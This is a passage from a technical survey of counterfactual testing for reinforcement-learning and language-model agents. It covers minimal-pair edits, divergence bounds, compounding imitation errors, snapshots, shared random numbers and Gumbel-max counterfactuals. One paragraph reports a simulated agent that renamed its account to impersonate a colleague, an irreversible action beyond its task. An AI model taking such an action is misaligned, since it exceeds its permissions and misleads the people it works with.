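A state can be unreachable even when every variable has a legal value. The taxi task has 500 combinations of values, but only 404 can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their destination. Elashkin and Grumberg include such states on purpose to learn what the policy responds to. A mistake in one of them helps show this, but it can't happen in use. Small edits are not necessarily safer. *RACCER* (2023) points out that two states can have similar features and yet be many actions apart, and measures the distance in actions instead. For example, a locked door differs from an open one in a single variable, but the robot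 has to fetch the key to open it. If the tester opens the door by changing that variable, a robot with a memory may be in a situation that contradicts its history.

A second feature can change because of how the tester presents the edit. The Atari agents in the study by Huber and colleagues receive four successive frames, which lets them detect motion. The researchers generated one edited frame and copied it four times, so the agent saw a game with no motion. If its action changed, the cause could have been the edit or the lack of motion. Comparing the result with the agent's action on the original frame, also copied four times, would separate the two. Padding a plan with 300 words has a similar problem, because it adds both irrelevant content and length. Comparing it with padding of the same length but different content would help to separate their effects.

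To check perception, the tester has to inspect the input that reaches the policy. Those Atari agents receive shrunken greyscale images. If a repainted wall has the same brightness as before, the two inputs are identical, and the agent passes the invariance test regardless of what it has learned. A directional test on the same feature guards against this kind of uninformative pass. *MetaAct* (2026) tested rules that block some of a language agent's actions, using 715 recorded actions from a simulated science laboratory. Four kinds of rewording of the goal changed no blocking decisions, while a rewrite that changed the goal's meaning produced 22 extra blocks. The extra blocks show that some of the rules use the goal. Others never use it, so rewording the goal could not have changed their decisions.

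Difficulty matters whenever the tester compares returns. In the DoorKey task, suppose the limit is 100 steps and moving the key lengthens the shortest solution from 20 steps to 40. The best possible return then falls from 0.82 to 0.64, so even a perfect robot appears to get worse. If a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, can find the shortest solution, it can measure this change. Otherwise, testers can use rougher checks, such as whether human players or an untrained model also do worse on the edited version.

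### Telling an agent's error from an impossible task

A planner can also check whether the task is still solvable. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that relies on this check. When an agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner finds a safe solution, and to the environment if the planner finds that none exists.

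The tester first lists the environment's variables, their allowed ranges and any dependencies, such as coordinates that must lie inside the grid. AIProbe divides each range into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so that the cases cover the whole range. It then samples start and goal states the same way. These cases usually differ in many features, so they are not minimal pairs, but a tester could check both halves of a pair against the same ranges and dependencies.

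The planner estimates how many actions separate the start from the goal, tries random action sequences of about that length in the simulator, and backs up when one leads to an unsafe state. If this fails, a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, is meant to confirm that the task is impossible. The planner does not use the agent's own model of the world.

Mehta and colleagues used five domains. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents have to occupy three landmarks without colliding. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks on rough ground. In Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and in Lava, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Besides the standard agent, they built three defective ones for each domain, with a feature missing from the agent's view of the state,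 a faulty reward, or both. The table gives average counts from 10,000 cases.

| Domain | Solvable cases | Unsolvable cases | Errors: standard agent | Errors: missing feature | Errors: faulty reward | Errors: both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
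| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

The Lava results best support the method. The standard agent failed in 6,815 cases, all of them unsolvable, so a tester who looked only at the failure rate would have blamed an agent that had made no mistakes. The defective agents made many more errors than the standard one in every domain except ACAS Xu, where they made fewer. The researchers found that the defective aircraft flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep them out of collisions.

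BipedalWalker is missing from the table because its physics engine is not fully deterministic and the planner can't handle that. The standard walker failed in about 7,880 of 10,000 cases, and AIProbe could not attribute any of these failures. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time in about 7,700 cases, even with 90 minutes per case. The standard agent failed about 7,990 times, but only about 1,200 of those failures received a verdict.

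A solution proves that a task is solvable, because anyone can replay it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable. In a comparison with 30 minutes per case, AIProbe's search labelled 817 Flappy Bird cases unsolvable, while breadth-first search alone established this for only 20 and ran out of time on most of the rest. Even when a solution exists, the agent isn't always at fault for failing. The planner can back out of a fatal step and try again, while an agent with a limited view might have had no way of knowing which route was safe.

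Mehta and colleagues also compared AIProbe with two fuzzers, programs that repeatedly mutate test cases in search of failures. AIProbe found more distinct failures than both in four of the five domains. The exception was Lava, where the fuzzer CureFuzz ran far more cases and found about 214,000 distinct failures to AIProbe's 6,800. The published counts for the standard ACAS Xu agent are inconsistent (54 failures in this comparison and 263 agent errors in the table above), so the exact numbers may be unreliable. GPT-4o, when asked to write cases that the agent would probably fail, produced more failures than AIProbe's sampling in most domains, but its cases usually covered less of the range of possible situations.

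### Are clean pairs possible in realistic settings?

Grid worlds and Atari games let the tester control almost everything, but Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that clean counterfactuals are "rarely possible" in realistic settings. They studied the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it worked on live websites. At each step the model received a description of the page and a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose an action that was not on the list, which the researchers call a hallucination.

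The researchers wanted to copy internal activations between a valid step and a hallucinated one to find which parts of the network were responsible. This requires two prompts that match except in one respect, but the valid and hallucinated steps came from different pages, tasks and histories. So they tried to construct pairs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen and running the model again. Only 38% of these edits produced a hallucination. One step later, the model chose the same action in both runs in 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words.

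The first part of the objection is about pairs that a researcher finds, so constructing pairs answers it. Both prompts had the same task, page and history at the edited step. The low rate of hallucination is a problem for copying activations, which needs two contrasting outcomes, but not for a behavioural test. In the other 62% of cases, the model correctly chose another action from the list.

Checking for second features and consistency would improve these pairs. The page description was identical in both prompts, so it may still have mentioned the element whose action had been removed from the list. A model that chose this element would have counted as hallucinating, although the element was on the page. The tester can fix this by removing the element from both the list and the description. The agent's history is harder to deal with. In a separate experiment, Aghzal and colleagues scrambled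 the network's representation of the action list. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history. Deleting the element there too would give the agent a false history. Testing only steps where the model hasn't used the element before avoids this, but excludes about half of the valid steps.

Checking the edit does not prevent the two runs from diverging. This edit made divergence almost certain because it removed the action the agent took in the original run. Removing a link the agent had not chosen would at least allow both runs to start the same way. Live websites also change between visits, so testers need to rerun the task without the edit to tell how much of the difference comes from the edit. Even with these precautions, the runs will diverge at some point if the edited feature affects what the agent does.

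## How one change spreads through an episode

When an edit slightly changes what the agent does, that difference can grow large by the end of the episode or disappear within a few steps. Which happens depends as much on the environment as on the agent.

### The chance that two runs have parted

Suppose the tester runs the robot twice, once with a wall painted blue and once without, and both runs use the same random numbers so that they don't diverge by chance alone. The runs stay in matching states for as long as the robot takes the same actions in both. Let e be the largest probability, over all these states, that the paint changes the robot's action.

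The runs still agree after one step with probability at least 1 − e. If they do, they face the same risk again, so they agree after two steps with probability at least (1 − e)², and after t steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ. The chance that the divergence step has come by step t therefore satisfies

P(parted by step t) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ.

For e = 0.02 and 50 steps, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. If the paint has exactly a 2% chance of changing the decision at each step, about 64% of pairs diverge within 50 steps.

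The same reasoning limits the difference in return. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The runs earn the same until they part, and from then on they can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the chances over T steps gives

gap in expected return ≤ Σ [1 − (1 − e)ᵗ] = T − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)ᵀ)/e,

which is 18.8 for the numbers above, out of a possible 50. Since 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ is never more than et, a simpler bound is eT(T + 1)/2, or 25.5. But if the robot returns to its old path immediately after every slip, each slip costs at most one step's reward. The expected number of slips is at most eT = 1, so the gap is at most about 1.

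| Steps | Chance of having parted | Largest gap in return | Simpler bound | Largest gap if every slip is repaired at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 18.8 | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 98% | 151.9 | 402.0 | 4.0 |

The simpler bound is useless for long episodes. At 200 steps it is twice the total reward available.

The limits on expected return hold even if the tester runs the two cases independently, because an average doesn't depend on how the runs are paired. The 64% figure does depend on the pairing, because an agent that chooses between two routes with equal probability will take a different route from an independent copy of itself half the time, even without an edit.

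### The same problem in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. The blue wall is a similar case because the paint changes only what the policy sees. The robot in the blue grid therefore acts like a second policy in the grey grid that copies the original with occasional mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such mistakes compound, and that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert with average probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

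J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, π the imitator and π* the expert.

With T = 50 and ε = 0.02, the extra cost can be 50, the maximum possible. This is more than 18.8 because ε is an average over the episode, while e is a limit at every step. An imitator that always errs at step 1, and would make no other mistake on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 1 in 50. If it can't recover from that first mistake, it incurs the full cost of 50. Similarly, in a paired test, an edit that changes 2% of an agent's actions might change occasional actions at random or the decisive action every time.

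If the risk is the same at every step, the two calculations agree. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) multiplies the chance that the first mistake comes at each step by the number of steps left:

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹.

For 50 steps and ε = 0.02, this sum is again 18.8.

These are worst cases, and the effect can be much smaller in real tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trained imitators with a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. They tested the imitators on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the total reward to the same range for every episode length. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with episode length.

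### Edits that change how the world works

If the tester makes the floor slippery, the runs can part even when the robot repeats its actions. The relevant result here is the simulation lemma, which limits the difference in value when one policy runs in two decision processes. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a version that no one can improve. Let e now be the largest share of the next state's probability that the edit moves elsewhere. After t steps, the two distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − e)ᵗ. If the rewards themselves are unchanged, then over T steps

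gap in expected return ≤ T − (1 − (1 − e)ᵀ)/e.

For e = 0.02 and 50 steps, this is 18.2, and the linear version gives 24.5. Both numbers are slightly lower than those for the painted wall because a changed transition can't affect the reward until the next step.

The original lemma is much looser than Lobel and Parr's version in long problems because it counts the full shift again at every step, even for runs that have already diverged. With a discount factor of 0.99 and e of 0.02, the original lemma gives a bound of 198 on the gap, although no return can exceed 100, while Lobel and Parr's version gives 66.4.

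The proof that the bound is tight uses a simple trap. In the original environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the edited one, the agent has a probability e at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The gap for this pair equals the bound.

### Recoverable and irreversible differences

How much a different action costs depends on what can happen afterwards. Ross and colleagues call the limit on this cost u. It is the most that one departure from the expert can add to the total cost if the expert takes over from the next step. They prove that

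J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the imitator itself visits. With 50 steps and ε = 0.02, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1, and at most 5 if u is 5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as T and the square returns. Foster and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for rewards the recoverability parameter.

In the DoorKey grid, a wrong turn wastes two steps, one to turn and one to turn back. If the floor contains lava, a single step forward can end the episode.

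However, u describes what happens if the expert takes over, while in a test the agent has to recover by itself. A wrong turn may lead the robot to a corner it never saw in training, and it may not find the way back even though that is only a few steps. The policy under test can therefore get stuck in an environment where a good policy would recover.

Some cases fall between full recovery and none. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a program uses its own last output as input. Their formula corresponds to a case where one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 2%, about 14.6 of 50 predictions are wrong on average, compared with 1 if errors didn't affect later predictions.

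Language-model agents can make irreversible changes to systems outside their own memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

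Wang and colleagues had a language model label the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that would have produced the same error again. These results show that a difference at the end of a run may originate near the beginning, but they can't show how often agents recover from such faults, because the sample contains only failed runs.

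A mistake can also raise the chance of further mistakes, because a language-model agent usually reads its own history before each action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) roughly estimates that agents kept repeating earlier errors in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). The researchers identified these cases by hand and note that judging whether a step was correct is subjective.

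The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls a fixed, independent risk at each step a useful null model for such agents, but finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. An average gap of 18.8 could therefore be far from the gap in almost every individual pair.

### Chaotic environments

The calculations so far count steps at which actions differ. The actions of a robot arm or a simulated walker are continuous quantities such as joint forces, so almost any edit changes every action slightly. Then e is close to 1, and the bounds are useless. The effect of the edit on the episode depends on whether these small differences grow or shrink.

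Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the Lyapunov exponent λ. A small initial difference δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after t steps. If λ is negative, the runs come back together, and if it is positive, they separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system allows. If λ is 0.1 per step, a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 92 steps, and making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by only about 23 steps.

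Young and Pugeault trained three types of agent on seven simulated control tasks with no randomness. In one walking task, runs that differed by only 0.0005 degrees in the initial angle of the walker's torso separated markedly after 50 steps and earned quite different total rewards. All three types of agent were chaotic on the walking and running tasks. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three types made the runs converge again. When the simulated bodies took no actions, small differences neither grew nor shrank, so the trained policies caused both the growth and the shrinking.

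The environment itself can also be unstable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode. When the agent copies discrete symbols, such as words, errors grow at most polynomially.

In a chaotic task, a large difference at the end is very weak evidence that the edited feature matters, because a tiny change to almost anything would have produced one. Rerunning the unedited episode doesn't reveal this problem if the simulator is deterministic, since each rerun repeats the original exactly. The tester needs to make an edit of the same size to a feature that should not matter and compare the effects of the two edits.

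### Edits that last one step and edits that stay

If the robot has no memory and sees a blue wall for only one step, the edit can directly change its action only at that step, so the edited and original runs diverge with probability at most 0.02. The expected gap between them over 50 steps is then at most 0.02 × 50 = 1, even if the robot can never recover from a changed action. If the wall stays blue for the whole episode, the limit rises to 18.8.

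Many edits that a tester makes once persist into later steps. A key moved to a new cell stays there until the robot picks it up. A false sentence added to one search result stays in a language-model agent's history, and the agent rereads it before every later decision. To limit this edit to one step, the tester would have to remove the sentence from the history at the next step.

The timing of a brief edit matters too. Young and Pugeault review earlier attacks on game-playing agents. The first attacks added noise to every observation. Later ones did serious damage with far fewer changes, for example by disturbing the agent only when its best action was much better than its worst. A test that edits one randomly chosen step may miss the few steps where the feature matters.

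### Three parts of the total effect

Suppose the robot normally reaches the goal in 20 steps. The tester puts a patch of mud on its route that takes five steps to cross instead of one, and the robot now needs 28 steps. The extra eight steps have three parts:

- The environment's own reaction adds 4 steps. If the robot repeated its old actions, it would wade through the mud and arrive in 24.
- The robot's immediate response saves 2. It goes round the mud, which costs two extra steps instead of four, and would arrive in 22 if it then carried on as before.
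- Its responses to later states add 6. The detour takes it past a box, which it stops to pick up and put down again.

The robot dealt with the mud well but has a problem with boxes. A tester who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that it copes badly with mud.

The size of each part depends on the order in which the tester adds them. On a dry floor, the robot's new actions would add 8 steps to the original 20. With the robot's old actions, the mud would add 4 steps. Together these make 12, but the actual increase is 8, because the robot's new route goes round the mud and avoids the extra steps of crossing it.

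Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a formula that always adds up. They study a change to one action in a run that has already taken place, with one or more agents acting afterwards. Let x be the actual action and x′ the alternative. Write Y(a, b) for the expected outcome if the action at that step is a, but all later actions are those the agents would have taken after b. Then

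total effect = Y(x′, x′) − Y(x, x),

effect through later actions = Y(x, x′) − Y(x, x),

reverse state effect = Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x′),

and the total effect equals the effect through later actions minus the reverse state effect. The reverse state effect measures what would change if the agents kept their new actions but the environment behaved as if the original action had never changed.

The same arithmetic works for the mud if x is the dry floor and x′ the muddy one. The effect through the robot's actions is 28 − 20 = 8 steps. Removing the mud while keeping the new actions changes nothing, so the reverse state effect is 0 and the formula gives 8 − 0 = 8 steps. This formula combines the robot's immediate and later responses. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (2023) separates immediate effects from delayed ones in a related way.

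In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

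In another experiment, a language model planner directed two robots that delivered coloured objects on a small grid. In the original run, both robots delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then forced the second robot to pick up a green object instead. The planner sent that robot to the green delivery point, and in one sample of the altered run the total reward was 199.0. The gain was only 15.8 because larger changes partly cancelled out. The delivery reward fell by 30, the penalties for crossing coloured cells fell by 45, and a shorter route added 0.8.

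The two parts of the decomposition also had opposite signs. The penalty for a green cell is 40 on average, but only 10 for a robot carrying a green object. Taking the green route with a pink object would have reduced the total reward, but the change of object more than made up for this. The planner's own share of the effect was zero because it couldn't act on the grid and its new instruction did not alter the reward.

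The researchers also intervened one step earlier, by making the planner tell the second robot to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but all of it now came from how the robot responded, and the reverse state effect was zero. Two changes can therefore have the same total effect but produce it in different ways.

The decomposition requires knowing how chance events would have turned out after a different action. Ordinary records of runs do not contain this information, so Triantafyllou and colleagues had to assume a particular relationship between chance and outcomes. They repeated the sepsis simulator analysis under five other versions of this assumption and reached similar conclusions. A tester who controls a simulator's random numbers can directly compute what would have happened after the different action.

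### Sensitivity and outcomes

A gap of 18.8 over 50 steps could come from an agent that has a 2% chance of changing its action at each step, in an environment where no mistake can be repaired. It could also come from an agent that changes its action in 38% of steps and loses one point each time before recovering. The second agent is about 19 times as sensitive to the edited feature. So a large gap in the final outcome does not show high sensitivity, and a tester can't rank features by their gaps without knowing how many points each change of action loses.

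Two runs can also have equal outcomes even when the agent responds to the feature. In the pole-balancing task that Young and Pugeault used, a tiny initial change made one type of agent's movements diverge permanently, but its rewards converged again because it kept moving within a region where every position earned a high reward. Effects on reward can also cancel out. If the green object in the delivery grid had been worth 15.8 less, the original and altered runs would have earned the same total, even though the robot carried different objects along different routes to different places.

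Sensitivity is easiest to measure before the divergence step, while the two situations still differ only in the edited feature. Testers can collect more of these comparisons by starting many short branches from saved snapshots instead of running each pair to the end.

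## Snapshots, replays and shared randomness

Because paired runs diverge, a tester has to decide how much of an episode to hold fixed before letting the agent act. Holding more fixed controls the comparison better but leaves less behaviour to observe.

### Asking for one action

In the narrowest design, the tester edits one feature of a single recorded history and asks the agent for its next action in both versions, without carrying out either. If the tester can read the policy's action probabilities, one call per version is enough. Suppose the DoorKey robot goes forward with probability 0.90 when the wall is grey and 0.75 when it is blue. The change in colour must have caused the drop, because the histories are otherwise the same.

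This measures the agent's immediate response to the edit. It needs no simulator, so it works on logs from live websites or real robots. But it cannot show whether the changed action matters, since a harmless wrong turn and a step into lava both count as one change. It also misses delayed responses. An agent that reads a warning at step 5 may not change its behavior until step 9, when the warning becomes relevant.

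### Branching from a snapshot

To observe the consequences, the tester saves a snapshot, makes the edit and runs the agent onwards many times, with and without it:

```
run the unedited episode up to step t
snap = save(environment, agent's memory, random-number state)

for i = 1 to N:
    for version in (unedited, edited):
        restore(snap)
        if version is edited:
            apply the edit
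            check that only the intended feature changed
        set the random seed to i
        run the agent for H steps or to the end
        record the actions and the return

effect = average edited return - average unedited return
```

The seed has to change between passes. Otherwise, restoring the snapshot would also restore the random-number generator's state, and in a fully controlled simulator every unedited branch would be identical.

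The result is the edit's average effect on the return from one state. A blue wall may matter a great deal at the start and not at all once the robot has reached the door, so one snapshot provides little information about the whole task. Taking snapshots at several steps of several episodes gives a more representative estimate, but only for states that the unedited agent reaches.

Branches are comparable only if the snapshot is complete. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the state of a language-model agent as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the outside environment, including files, databases and the time. If the snapshot omits the agent's memory, for example, each branch starts with an agent that has no record of its earlier actions. To check a simulator, the tester can restore the same snapshot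 twice with the same seed and no edit. If the two runs differ, something is missing from the snapshot or outside the tester's control.

### Replaying a recorded prefix

Some environments can't save their state but can be restarted. The tester then repeats the recorded actions up to step t, makes the edit and lets the agent choose from there. This estimates the same effect as a snapshot would if the replay reaches the same state as before, but in a random environment it may not. For example, the robot might slip on its third move, so that the recorded "pick up" happens one cell away from the key. The tester should compare each observation with the recording and discard replays that don't match.

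Making the edit before the replay isolates the environment's own reaction, as in the mud example. But the recorded actions can stop making sense in the edited environment. If the tester moves the key, the replayed robot will try to pick it up from an empty cell, and the agent will take over in a situation it would never have created.

### Whole episodes and regular returns

Running complete episodes in pairs, with the edit present from the start, estimates the edit's total effect on the return. This estimate is relevant to someone who wants to know how much worse the robot would do in a building with blue walls. It includes the edit's influence on which states the robot reaches, which a test from a saved state leaves out. But much of each run comes after the divergence step, so it's hard to tell which decision caused a difference in return.

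A compromise is to return the edited run to the original path at fixed intervals. The tester records an unedited episode, saving a snapshot every k steps, and then runs the edited agent for k steps from each snapshot.

If an episode has 50 steps and the paint has a 2% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, a single pair of whole runs gives on average about 32 steps at which the two situations differ only in the paint. Returning every 10 steps raises this to about 46, and returning at every step gives all 50. But with returns every k steps, the tester sees at most k steps of consequences. If a wrong turn at step 8 would leave the robot stuck at step 30, returning every 10 steps hides the failure. Returning also erases whatever the agent learned from the edit, so an agent that would have got used to the blue wall by step 20 encounters it as new each time.

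### Sharing random numbers

Giving both runs of a pair the same luck makes their difference less noisy. Statisticians call this common random numbers. Let Y₀ and Y₁ be the returns without and with the edit. As Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, set out, the average difference over M pairs has variance

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M.

If each return has a variance of 100 and the runs are independent, the mean difference over M pairs has a variance of 200/M. If shared randomness gives the paired returns a correlation of 0.9, that variance falls to 20/M, so the tester needs a tenth as many pairs for the same precision.

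The usual way to share randomness is to start both runs with the same seed. This gives them the same list of random numbers, but each run takes the next number whenever it needs one, so they stay aligned only while both have made the same number of draws.

Suppose the robot's room also contains a ball that rolls at random. When the robot moves forward, the simulator takes the next number from its random list, and the robot slips if that number is below 0.1. Turning uses no number. The ball then takes the next number and rolls left if it is below 0.5 and right otherwise. Suppose the list begins 0.31, 0.84. In the grey grid, the robot moves forward using 0.31, so the ball gets 0.84 and rolls right. In the blue grid, the robot turns, so the ball gets 0.31 and rolls left. If the ball later blocks the door in one grid, this will look like an effect of the paint, even though it happened because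 the ball got a different random number.

A fixed level seed makes a game generate the same layout twice, but the draws during play can still fall out of step. When they do, the average difference over many seeds is still correct but less precise, and individual pairs are no longer meaningful. Buffalo and colleagues point out that the covariance can become negative, in which case sharing a seed is worse than using independent ones.

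### A random number for each event

Giving slips and ball movements separate lists of random numbers fixes the example, but the problem would return with a second ball. If both balls share a list and the robot picks one up, the other gets the numbers that the first would have used.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) divided the lists much more finely for epidemic simulations in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Each type of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own stream of random numbers. At each time step, the program moves the stream to a position that depends only on the step, and each simulated person uses the number in their own slot. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

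Buffalo and colleagues dispense with lists altogether. They compute each random number directly from the seed and a name for the event,

U = g(seed, event name),

where g is a function that scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random. The name might be "ball 2 rolls, step 12". If the robot has picked up ball 1, the program never asks for that ball's number, and nothing else shifts. The extra cost is modest. Of two suitable generators, one is about 5% faster than the widely used Mersenne Twister and the other about half as fast, before counting the time needed to compute the names.

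Someone still has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. If the blue robot makes an extra turn, its third forward move happens one step later than the grey robot's, so naming slips by step number pairs different events than naming them by move number. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees a different health worker in the second simulation. The random draw for infection could be tied to the appointment or to that particular patient and worker. Both choices are coherent, but they suit different questions. The name should also leave out anything the edit changes, such as the robot's reward so far, or the random draw will change too.

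Their paper also suggests a check. A vaccine with no effect should leave a simulated epidemic unchanged, even if the program draws an extra random number for each person who receives it. The equivalent in the robot's grid is an edit that only uses up one random number. If this changes the outcome, the two runs are no longer using the same random numbers for the same events. That mismatch may still occur in other situations even if the outcome stays the same in this one.

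### Working back from a recorded episode

Sometimes a tester can't rerun an episode and has only a record of it, such as a patient's treatment history. The outcome is still evidence of the luck involved. If a patient recovered despite poor odds, the same luck might have helped under another treatment too.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. It requires a list of possible next states and their probabilities under every action, either known or estimated from data. At each recorded step:

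1. For each possible next state i, draw a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and compute gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). Statisticians call this Gumbel noise.
2. Add gᵢ to log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i under the action in the record, and find the state with the largest total. This rule selects each state with probability exactly pᵢ.
3. Keep the noise only if the selected state is the one that actually followed. Otherwise, draw again.
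4. Replace pᵢ with the probability of state i under the alternative action, keep the same noise, and find the largest total again. That state is the counterfactual outcome.

The next step starts from the counterfactual state and uses noise inferred from the next recorded transition. Repeating the whole procedure gives a range of possible histories. As long as the alternative policy chooses the recorded actions, the reconstruction matches the record exactly.

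Oberst and Sontag tried this on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They deliberately trained a treatment policy on data that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was worse. The counterfactual average overestimated the new policy just as much, because it relied on the same incomplete model. The individual histories were still informative. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but, according to the reconstruction, would have survived under the new policy. In one of these histories, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

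*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) uses the same model to search for better decisions. Its algorithm finds the choices with the best expected outcome, changing at most k of the recorded actions. It adds to each state a count of the changes made so far, and works backwards from the last step. With k = 1, a tester could use it to find the one decision in a failed episode where a change would have most improved the expected outcome.

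### Why data cannot settle the answer

Many rules reproduce the same probabilities as the Gumbel rule. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible next states. Another way to choose among them is to lay the states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. The order of the states doesn't affect how often each one occurs.

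The order of the states can completely change the counterfactual. Suppose state 2 followed the recorded action. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, state 3 occupies that stretch of the line, so state 3 would certainly have followed. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, state 4 would certainly have followed instead. No experiment could distinguish the two orders, because nobody can observe the same moment under both actions.

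| Next state | Probability, recorded action | Probability, alternative action | Counterfactual, order 1-2-3-4 | Counterfactual, order 1-2-4-3 | Counterfactual, Gumbel rule | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 to 0.5 |

Oberst and Sontag prefer the Gumbel rule because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome can switch from the observed state to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. This excludes state 3, which the alternative action made less likely. The condition is plausible, but it's an assumption that data can't confirm.

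The bounds in the last column come from formulas in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), which give the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible causal model allows. With no further assumptions, states 2, 3 and 4 could each have any probability from 0 to 1. The table's bounds are narrower because they assume counterfactual stability and a second condition. Under that condition, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely.

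The bounds are less useful in more random environments. Their average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a much more random version. Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to choose policies with the best worst case. In the more random grid, the worst-case value averaged −81 for these policies and −230 for policies based on the Gumbel rule. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster, because they need no sampling. But they require the true transition probabilities, which the sepsis example lacked.

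A similar ambiguity exists in simulators. A program that picks the next state by drawing one random number and reading down an ordered list of possible states uses one of these rules. If the edit changes the probabilities, sharing that number between two runs gives a counterfactual that depends on the order of the list. The average effect doesn't, so averages are safer to report than claims that a particular run would have succeeded without the edit.

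### Language models that vary at temperature zero

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks them, and at zero it always picks the most probable token. In principle, two unedited runs at temperature zero should be identical.

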